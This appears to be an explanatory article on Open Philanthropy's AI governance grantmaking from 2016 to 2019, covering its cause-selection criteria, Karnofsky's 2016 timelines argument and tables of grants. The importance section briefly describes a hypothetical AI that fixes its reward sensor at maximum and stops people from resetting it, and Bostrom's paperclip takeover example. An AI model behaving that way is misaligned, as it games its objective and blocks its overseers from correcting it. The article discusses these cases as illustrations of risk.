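# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI governance and strategy, 2016 to 2019

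## Open Philanthropy and the state of AI-risk funding in 2015

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaker that acted on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes mostly from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. Between 2016 and 2019 it became a major funder of work on how companies and governments should handle advanced AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and said it had by then helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

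Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence behind them and recommends them to donors of any size. In 2011 it opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, which had no such restriction, and Labs teamed up with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. The partners renamed the project the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated it from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the split was partly meant to keep more debatable grants from damaging GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The new company employed the staff who investigated and recommended grants. The money normally came from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund, an account through which a donor directs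 gifts to charities. Tuna and Moskovitz held two of the five seats on the company's board, alongside Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger, so the funders helped oversee the organization that advised them.

### How it chose what to fund

In a December 2017 talk in San Francisco, Karnofsky said that GiveWell had started from the problem of a donor with perhaps $5,000 and a few hours to think (transcript in GiveWell 2018). Tuna and Moskovitz had possibly billions of dollars and decades to spend them, so they could hire specialists or fund the creation of new organisations.

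Open Philanthropy therefore began by choosing causes, which it judged on three criteria. Importance means how many people a success would affect, and how deeply. Neglectedness means how little money and attention the problem already gets, since a funder who enters a field while it is small can transform it, rather than mostly adding to existing funding. Tractability means whether anyone can see how the money could produce a result. After picking a cause, the organisation hired someone to lead it and deferred to that person a good deal. Karnofsky described the rule for this in the same talk. He and Tuna wanted to be convinced by the grants that made up half of a program officer's spending. For another 40%, they needed only to see how a better-informed person might favour the grant, and the officer had close to full discretion over the last 10%.

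The looseness was deliberate. In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy described its policy of "hits-based giving", which accepts that most grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes. For example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths (0.1 × 5,000 = 500). Open Philanthropy counted the two as equally good.

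Arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer the gamble, so Karnofsky, who wrote the essay, argued for it from history. His main example was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving more than a billion people from starvation. One success on that scale would make up for many failures, though he conceded that survivorship bias might make such examples look more persuasive than they are. He also concluded that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert consensus, or go to extremes to avoid conflicts of interest, since the best ideas may well come from friends who share its outlook.

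The AI grants are hard to judge for two reasons. Most grants made under this approach are expected to fail, so a few failures are little evidence against it. The illustration also assumes that a grant can do no worse than achieve nothing, but a grant to influence policy can do harm. If the risky grant also had a 10% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 lives saved to zero. Karnofsky did tell staff to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, but with AI policy in 2015 it was often unclear which outcome would be the best and which the worst.

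### Some terms

Open Philanthropy coined the term "transformative AI", which came into use in May 2016, the same month Karnofsky published his argument for making AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on an AI's effects, so the system need not resemble a human mind. A system that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some world-changing technology would qualify even if it did everything else badly.

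AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, even when the systems are far more capable than the designers. AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that shape how AI affects society. This definition of governance is roughly the one Luke Muehlhauser gave in 2020, writing for Open Philanthropy, and it is broad enough to include both a treaty and a laboratory's internal rule about publishing research.

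Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on people far in the future deserve heavy weight, largely because there could be so many of those people. Open Philanthropy's early documents mostly discuss this idea in terms of "global catastrophic risks". Berger used the phrase in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* to mean risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course, which is a stricter test than a large death toll.

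### The field in 2015

Very few people worked on such risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI alignment, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have budget figures. Commercial AI research had much more money. Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind for $500 million, and at the end of 2015 the backers of a new laboratory, OpenAI, committed $1 billion to it.

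Much of the attention the subject did get came from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute. He argued that AI might become far more capable very quickly once it reached roughly human ability, and that such a system with a badly specified goal could take control of the resources it needed, at humanity's expense. In his best-known example, an AI running a paperclip factory converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.

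The reception was mixed. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Other critics replied to Bostrom in an online symposium, *The Myth of AI*. Open Philanthropy's staff read it as representative of the opposition and found it largely unconvincing. They agreed with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, that many critics were attacking a story about conscious, resentful machines. Bostrom worried instead about a machine that faithfully pursues the wrong objective.

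Still, at least one observer thought the mood had shifted. *The AI Safety Landscape* (Peter, 2016), a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, recalled that in mid-2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI could complain, somewhat plausibly, that virtually nobody outside his institute worked on existential risk from AI. By 2016, Peter found it hard to tell one of MIRI's talks apart from a talk by a researcher with mainstream affiliations, and gave the book much of the credit.

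The 2015 survey also shows an early interest in governance. Staff noted that MIRI and the Oxford institute had concentrated on loss of control and paid much less attention to governments using AI for war, surveillance or political domination. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a researcher at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, suggested that military uses might be among the most serious and least studied risks. For example, nuclear deterrence could become less stable if one country merely expected another to automate the management of its armed forces. Staff thought these dangers could be as important as loss of control.

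They wrote that advocating regulation would be premature because nobody yet understood the risks or the policy options well. But they guessed that careful policy research would make bad regulation less likely, since regulation might arrive anyway and would be better if people had thought about it first.

### Puerto Rico and the first grant

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Many AI researchers then signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research. GiveWell had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists seemed to ignore the arguments about AI risk. It paused that work when it heard about the conference, and sent two representatives.

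In GiveWell's March 2015 *Open Philanthropy Project update*, staff described the conference as a "major update" to their views and the cause as highly important. They still ranked AI risk behind biosecurity, and they did not know whether another funder was needed after Musk's contribution.

It is debatable how much the letter should have influenced the staff. They admitted that they could not tell how many signatories meant to endorse work on loss of control in particular, but argued that this hardly mattered. If the signatories did endorse such work, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the problem were failing to do so, which was also a reason to invest. But since this argument reaches the same conclusion whatever the signatories believed, it gives no reason to treat their signatures as evidence that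 the danger is real. It works better as an argument that the problem was neglected, since inattention among experts leaves more for a funder to do.

The institute next issued a request for proposals, with about $6 million of Musk's money to distribute. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Amodei and Howie Lempel, the program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. Musk's terms worsened the shortfall by requiring the institute to spend his money evenly, $2 million a year for three years. Every one-year or two-year project it chose therefore left money in the later years that it could not use. Open Philanthropy settled on a grant of $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the review panel placed among the strongest.

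The money helped fund 37 projects. Most were technical, such as learning human preferences from behaviour or getting AI systems to explain their decisions. A few concerned policy: a Stanford study of how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, a project on "meaningful human control" of weapons, and a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy.

In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line before the grant. After a year, six of those eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. After a brief look at the programme's six policy and strategy projects, staff thought it unlikely that they would have wanted to fund any of them directly, though they had little confidence in that judgement. Even so, it suggests that in 2015 AI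 governance lacked projects Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, as well as money.

The grant had a clearer effect on Open Philanthropy's plans than on the field. In September, Karnofsky (2015) reported in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that the cause had become a higher priority and might need a full-time specialist. He also thought that his staff had spent too long on the grant, which took time away from their search for someone to run biosecurity.

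### The people

GiveWell's write-up of the grant ends with a list of personal connections that includes nearly everyone important to the later grants. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), helped the Future of Life Institute run the competition and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in the decision, was Dewey's friend and had worked with him at FHI, where Beckstead was still a research associate. Beckstead also became a program officer. Luke Muehlhauser had been executive director of MIRI before he joined GiveWell as an analyst, and he later led the grantmaking on AI governance. Helen Toner, another analyst, shared a house with MIRI's new director, Nate Soares. She later helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. People from MIRI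 and FHI were among the applicants.

Karnofsky, who approved grants with Tuna and led the organisation through this period, had criticised MIRI at length in 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. The people in this small circle therefore did not always agree. In a field of five organisations, a funder could hardly have found experts who did not know the applicants, and Open Philanthropy's disclosures were unusually frank. It stopped publishing such details in August 2017, shortly before its governance grants grew large.

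### What the field spent

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts, Seb Farquhar tried to add up the budgets of everyone working explicitly on the risks of superintelligent machines. He sorted the budgets by type of work. His "strategy" category includes policy, international relations and broad thinking about how AI might develop.

| Year | Whole field ($m) | Technical safety ($m) | Strategy ($m) | Strategy's share |
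|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 46% |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 2.35 | 0.93 | 28% |
| 2016 | 6.56 | about 4.65 | about 1.50 | 23% |

Spending on strategy grew in dollars but fell as a share of the total. In 2015, all of it was at the Future of Humanity Institute and its new policy research centre. Most of it paid for what the institute called macrostrategy, which is fairly remote from advice that a legislator could use. The only entry under international relations is a small team at Yale around Allan Dafoe, who later led Oxford's governance of AI programme, with $20,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Future of Life Institute was larger than the entire 2015 strategy budget, though it was spread over several years and went mostly to technical work.

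These numbers are partly guesses, as Farquhar acknowledged. He estimated company spending from conversations about how researchers divided their time, assuming a flat $300,000 per researcher, and the Yale figure is a guess. The budgets include $150,000 of safety work by OpenAI in 2015, although OpenAI existed for only about three weeks of that year. Farquhar wrote that strategy spending grew by about 20% in 2016, but his itemised budgets imply growth closer to 60%. He also left out everyone working on near-term AI policy, such as privacy or liability for driverless cars, so the table doesn't measure AI policy work as a whole. Errors of this size would not eliminate the gap between technical and strategic work in 2016. Farquhar thought the gap was probably due to the lack of a clear route into non-technical work, and he suggested that an existing university might set up a master's or doctoral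 programme to provide one.

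## The 2016 case for advanced AI as a philanthropic opportunity

In May 2016 Karnofsky published two posts on advanced AI. In the first he forecast when it might arrive, and in the second he explained why Open Philanthropy would make its risks a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy was committing mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky called the decision a bet, did not expect to find many large grants right away, and promised a formal review after about a year. He argued for it using the organisation's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

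### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do good on the whole, and thought the systems of 2016 did not pose the dangers he had in mind. He was concerned about transformative AI, which he thought had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He saw two main ways it could cause a global catastrophe.

One risk was misuse. AI might greatly speed up the development of some powerful technology, and a dictator or a terrorist group might get hold of it. Karnofsky called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought it could be permanent.

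The other was an accident. Programmers might specify a goal that differs from what they meant, or a system might fail to notice that its circumstances had changed. Karnofsky gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward and could only work the controls. A far more capable system acting in the real world might find a way to fix the sensor that reports its reward at the maximum and stop anyone from changing it back. This would satisfy the goal as the programmers wrote it. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a system would find this strategy only once it was sophisticated enough. Karnofsky added that institutions racing to deploy AI might neglect precautions, though he wrote little about which institutions.

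He ranked job losses below both because he thought they would probably come gradually, leaving time to respond, and were less likely to amount to a global catastrophe. Other people were also already paying them more attention.

Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall probability of a catastrophic accident was not high, since people would take measures to prevent one, though he had encountered very large differences of opinion about this. The difference between accidents and misuse matters for governance because technical research, the natural remedy for accidents, does little to stop a dictator whose AI works as intended. When Karnofsky described the policy institutions he wanted to see, he said he was particularly interested in ways to reduce misuse.

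### The forecast and the evidence for it

Karnofsky estimated the probability as "at least 10%" with moderate robustness and "at least 1%" with high robustness. He meant that if the question were investigated as thoroughly as possible, he was fairly confident the resulting estimate would be 10% or more, and highly confident it would be 1% or more.

He also gave a more detailed definition of transformative AI, to help people judge later whether it had arrived. It covered AI that could stand in for human scientists, and AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or the work that earned most of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. It also covered any AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drove a transition as large as the industrial revolution.

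Public evidence about when advanced AI would arrive was thin. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, found only one expert survey without serious flaws in its choice of participants. In that survey, the 100 most-cited living AI scientists were asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. The mean dates were 2034 and 2072, and the standard deviation for the 50% date was 110 years. Muehlhauser trusted forecasts based on computer hardware trends even less, partly because estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. His answer to the title's question was "Very little." His own 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years, and he described it as unstable.

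Muehlhauser also raised a worry that applies to a 20-year forecast. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because they see no path to it arriving sooner and would sound overconfident giving a later date. The median published forecast did seem to have moved back by about one year per calendar year, as it would if forecasters had this habit.

Karnofsky agreed that the surveys provided little guidance and put more weight on private discussions. His main advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three machine-learning researchers he described as close friends and relatively junior. With three other early-career researchers, they were drafting a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that AI researchers had not yet reproduced.

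Karnofsky concluded from these discussions that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and that none obviously required decades of trial and error. Recent results made this easier to believe. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% to 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The same general method, deep learning, had helped a computer beat one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. The combined opinion of the people drafting the list suggested a probability of 10% or more.

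He chose 20 years because philanthropy is slow. If building a field takes decades, a technology that might arrive in two decades is already urgent. He wrote that without the forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

### The expected-value argument

Karnofsky published no cost-effectiveness estimate for AI. He argued that the stakes were higher than in any of Open Philanthropy's US policy causes, and that the difference more than made up for a 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years.

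Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that transformative AI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, and that $100 million of grants would cut this risk by a thousandth. With a 10% chance of transformative AI, the grants save 7.4 billion × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 37,000 lives in expectation. The table varies one assumption at a time. Only the probabilities in the second column come from Karnofsky.

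| Illustration | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Net cut in the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% floor | 10% | 0.1% | 37,000 | $2,700 |
| The 1% floor | 1% | 0.1% | 3,700 | $27,000 |
| The 10% floor, but the grants may backfire | 10% | 0.01% | 3,700 | $27,000 |

In the first row, the grants cost about as much per life as the grant in the essay on hits-based giving that was certain to prevent 500 deaths for $1 million. At the 1% floor, they cost ten times as much. Counting future generations would multiply every row by the same amount and make even the second row look excellent, so the 10% figure matters most to people who give the far future little weight.

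The last row assumes a 55% chance that the grants reduce the risk by a thousandth and a 45% chance that they increase it by the same amount. This weakens the case as much as lowering the forecast from 10% to 1%. Karnofsky devoted a whole post to the forecast but wrote much less about whether a given policy grant would help or harm, although he warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good.

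### Neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky thought the cause was highly neglected, "particularly by philanthropists". Elon Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. The few organisations that worked on the risks had little overlap with mainstream AI research.

Karnofsky wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to think through different scenarios for transformative AI and how governments, companies and individual researchers should react in each. They would also work with AI researchers to find signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. He suggested they could start with nearer-term questions, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance. He admitted that the large AI laboratories might end up doing all of this work themselves.

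Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He used to think that AI methods would change so much by then that present research would be irrelevant. The 10% forecast, which also supported the case for importance, weakened this objection because transformative AI that arrived within 20 years would be more likely to resemble the systems of 2016.

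This reply works better for technical research than for policy. A result about reinforcement learning can stay useful as long as people use the method. Advice to a government depends on who is in office and what the public is worried about, and both can change several times in 20 years.

For policy, Karnofsky relied on the more general claim that philanthropy is good at steadily supporting fields and institutions as they grow. Open Philanthropy took the same approach to immigration policy and macroeconomic stabilisation. The approach meant backing groups for their leadership and mission, without expecting quick results. Even if the first projects proved useless, more people would understand the problem when it became pressing.

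Daniel Dewey, who ran much of the AI grantmaking, conceded in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might not be the right strategy, but thought it at least gave the funder something to measure. However, the number of people in a field does not show whether they are reducing the risk. Karnofsky believed that the history of philanthropy offered ample precedent, but his staff were still looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow.

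On tractability, Karnofsky saw only "a reasonable amount of potential" if more people and institutions worked on the problem, but he thought this was enough given the cause's importance and neglectedness. Few grants were ready to make, which was partly why he was investing staff time first.

### What the case said about policy

Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. It could slow the development of AI systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, and it could drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that anyone he funded to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which could lead to the regulation he wanted to avoid.

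Karnofsky did not see this as a reason to avoid funding policy work altogether. He argued that AI was already attracting attention, some of it exaggerated, and that premature regulation was therefore "already a live risk". He was interested in supporting institutions that could give credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. Open Philanthropy's staff had made a similar guess in 2015, but Karnofsky now described a type of institution he might fund.

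The argument depends on comparing a future in which officials hear from careful analysts with one in which they hear only from alarmed ones. The comparison is plausible, but Karnofsky named no pending law or proposal to show how close premature regulation was. Funding analysts also leaves an incentive problem, because one who concludes that governments should wait 20 years gives the funder little reason to make another grant. The funder would have to keep rewarding people for saying that nothing needed to be done yet.

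Karnofsky also thought that technical research could help indirectly with misuse. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could focus more on misuse, and if accidents proved hard to prevent, the research would be very valuable in itself. He was more confident in technical work than in policy work, on which he described his view as preliminary, perhaps partly because he expected technical work to be useful in either case.

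### The researchers and the reservations

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy's staff tested their views in conversations with AI researchers they did not already know well, and particularly sought out sceptics. They had requested 35 conversations and held 25 by the time of the second post. About three quarters of the 25 were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers who had a view seemed generally supportive.

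This is weak evidence. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent ones who the staff suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the staff probably missed some of the most critical views. The staff were also describing plans to fund the researchers' own field, which gave the researchers a reason to respond favourably. Karnofsky said the conversations made him only slightly more positive, and a larger change would be hard to justify.

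He ended with a list of reservations. His thinking might be distorted by an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Publicity about the risks might encourage crude media stories and turn AI researchers against the subject. Planning for something so distant and poorly understood might be futile. Catastrophic accidents might also prove fairly easy to prevent, which would make the early work look like a waste. He thought a philanthropist in his position should take the risk anyway.

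### What a reader could not check

The risk of an echo chamber is the most serious of these reservations, because the forecast relied heavily on the advisers. Karnofsky wrote that he could find no solid justification for a probability below 10%. This proves little by itself, because Muehlhauser's review contains no solid justification for a probability above 10% either. Karnofsky had previously argued against acting on a probability merely because nobody could show that it was tiny, and he explained why he thought this case was different.

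His main reason was that he would have given a much lower number if the investigation had found a longer and more varied list of open problems, or if the advisers had been more doubtful. He also pointed out that he gave some exotic technologies less than a 10% chance, such as 5% or less for meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

This is a reasonable defence, but a reader in 2016 could not test it because the advisers had not published their list and the conversations were undocumented. Even with the list, a reader would have had to trust that the advisers had chosen the right problems and judged their difficulty well. Karnofsky acknowledged this, saying he did not expect outsiders to reach his view unless they became experts or built their own trusted relationships with experts.

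In September, Karnofsky explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* why he no longer expected outside experts to settle the matter. He had once been a sceptic, assuming that computer scientists ignored these risks because they had good counterarguments. He concluded instead that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that most researchers had not engaged with the arguments. He therefore became less inclined to count a lack of expert endorsement against an idea, and more inclined to give weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. Both changes make sense if there are no experts. But Karnofsky had met all three of his main advisers through GiveWell and effective altruism, so the changes also made it harder for people outside that circle to correct a mistake that everyone in it shared.

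A record of past forecasts would have helped show how much to trust a new one. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such a record among forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found it difficult to learn much of value, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score.

### The forecast in late 2026

By December 2026, just over half of the 20 years had passed without a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Whether or not one happens by 2036, the outcome cannot strictly refute a forecast of "at least 10%". But Karnofsky had defined robustness as a prediction about what further investigation would find, and Open Philanthropy later did some of that investigation.

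*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the results. One Open Philanthropy report estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with brains and with evolution. Its best guess was an 18% chance by 2036, with a conservative estimate of 2% and an aggressive one of 45%. Another report, which started from general facts such as how long researchers had been working on AI, gave 8%. The two main estimates, 18% and 8%, fall on either side of 10% and well above 1%, so both of Karnofsky's claims held up fairly well, though his own organisation did the checking. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, he still put the chance at "more than" 10% by 2036, and at 50% by 2060.

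Estimates have risen a great deal since then. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the 10% figure had "felt very bold at the time" and that some of these early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. When they wrote, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task, would arrive in June 2033.

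Forecasts for nearer milestones have moved too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecast dates were slightly earlier again.

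The passage of time alone would have lowered the estimate. If the original 10% had been spread evenly over the 20 years, someone who saw the first ten pass uneventfully and learned nothing else would now give about 5% for the rest. The estimates rose because AI improved faster than most people expected, especially in some areas. Levermore (2023) scored a set of expert forecasts from 2016 and judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts predicted, while robotics and game playing had progressed more slowly.

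The 10% estimate now looks too low, but by how much depends on the definition of advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on computing power required AI that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year, which she called a very extreme standard. In December 2025, Matthew Barnett gave a median of about 2045 for meeting that standard. Even that median is compatible with a chance of well over 10% by 2036.

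Barnett was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who thought that Open Philanthropy had been far too cautious. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) compared conceding a 10% chance by 2036 to being on a sinking steamship and conceding a 10% chance that it would sink within the week. He was mainly criticising the organisation's position around 2020, when he understood its median forecast to be 30 years away. Yudkowsky had also criticised the Future of Humanity Institute, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, responded to that criticism. In 2017 Ord had asked well-known staff there for their AGI forecasts, and the eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. People close to Open Philanthropy were thus giving even odds of AGI by a date for which Karnofsky had publicly defended only a probability of at least 10%.

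Yudkowsky's challenge, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, replied. He now put the chance above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", and accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he defended the decisions, writing that a chance of 10% to 50% had been plenty to justify urgent action and that he had spent considerable time on what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. If he was right, a more accurate forecast in 2016 could have led to fewer governance grants.

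## Where the money went: the grants, the sums and the fellowships

How much Open Philanthropy spent on AI governance depends on what counts as governance. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed, in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the grants that he and his colleagues had made at least partly in the hope of influencing AI governance. Many also paid for something else, such as technical research or work on pandemics, so he estimated the share of each grant that had supported governance and sorted the grants into three bands: under 35%, 35% to 90%, and over 90%. He called the estimates "just guesses" and gave them no official role in budgeting.

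He listed 19 grants for 2016 to 2019. The amounts and dates below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | under 35% |
| June 2016 | George Mason University, for Robin Hanson | $277,435 | over 90% |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | 35–90% |
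| December 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | 35–90% |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 35–90% |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $1,995,425 | under 35% |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | over 90% |
| May 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | under 35% |
| July 2017 | Yale University, for Allan Dafoe | $299,320 | over 90% |
| August 2017 | Center for a New American Security, for Richard Danzig | $260,000 | over 90% |
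| February 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $510,000 | under 35% |
| June 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | 35–90% |
| June 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | under 35% |
| July 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $12,250,810 | under 35% |
| July 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | over 90% |
| September 2018 | Center for a New American Security, for Danzig | $400,352 | over 90% |
| 2018 | Oxford University, for Dafoe | $429,770 | over 90% |
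| January 2019 | Georgetown University, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55,000,000 | over 90% |
| February 2019 | 80,000 Hours | $4,795,803 | under 35% |

The $12.3 million figure for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* covers a series of awards worth up to £13.4 million over three years, some of them conditional on successful hiring. Staff updated the amount five times, most recently in January 2021, so it probably includes money committed after 2019.

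Muehlhauser's list also has at least one odd gap. It includes 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, for 2018 and 2019, but omits the $1,125,000 the charity received in 2017. Including that grant would add less than $0.4 million if less than 35% of it supported governance.

### How much of the money paid for governance

The 19 grants total $108.9 million. Governance received between $63.4 million and $92.9 million of this, depending on where each grant falls within its band.

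| Grants | Total ($m) | Lowest governance sum ($m) | Highest governance sum ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% governance (8 grants) | 58.6 | 52.7 | 58.6 |
| 35% to 90% (4 grants) | 30.3 | 10.6 | 27.3 |
| Under 35% (7 grants) | 20.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| All 19 grants | 108.9 | 63.4 | 92.9 |
| All except Georgetown | 53.9 | 13.9 | 37.9 |
| All except Georgetown and OpenAI | 23.9 | 3.4 | 10.9 |

Georgetown received 94% of the money in the top band. The other seven grants in that band totaled $3.6 million, including $1.5 million to UCLA, and averaged $1.2 million a year from 2016 to 2018. Farquhar had estimated that the whole field spent about $1.5 million on strategy in 2016, so these grants were large for the field, though small for Open Philanthropy. The Georgetown grant then provided $11 million a year for five years.

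Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million a year for three years in general support, along with a partnership that put Karnofsky on its board. Between $10.5 million and $27 million of this could count as governance funding, depending on the share assumed. Even the lower figure is almost three times the combined total of the seven small governance grants. Whether Open Philanthropy was a major or modest funder of AI governance before 2019 therefore depends largely on how one classifies the OpenAI grant.

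Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk in 2017 at about $40 million. OpenAI received $30 million, and three technical grants to MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford totaled $6.5 million, which left about $3.5 million for everything else. UCLA and Yale received $1.8 million for governance, less than 5% of the $40 million. Adding the governance part of the OpenAI grant raises the share to between 31% and 72%.

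Open Philanthropy gave about $20 million each to criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare that year, and about $15 million to biosecurity. Without the grant to OpenAI, AI risk would have ranked last of these four causes, with $10 million.

Comparisons between years are harder still because the Georgetown grant has two dates. Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, counted it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018, but the award date in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* is January 2019. Karnofsky had earlier noted that grants often took months to finalise after staff recommended them, which probably explains the difference. Grants in the top band totalled $1.2 million in 2018 and $55 million in 2019 by award date, but $56.2 million in 2018 and nothing in 2019 by recommendation date.

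The giving was uneven. Muehlhauser listed no grants from March to December 2019, but 17 for 2020. He explained that spending varied with how much time staff had for the area and which opportunities they happened to find.

Grants in the lowest band may have provided substantial funding for governance. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford $429,770 specifically for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI, and its much larger award to FHI that year also supported his governance programme. If a fifth of the FHI award paid for governance, it provided about $2.5 million, nearly six times as much as the dedicated grant. But some grants in the band probably did very little for governance. For example, Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, a $100,000 grant from 2017, went mainly towards running a call for technical research proposals.

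### The smaller grants

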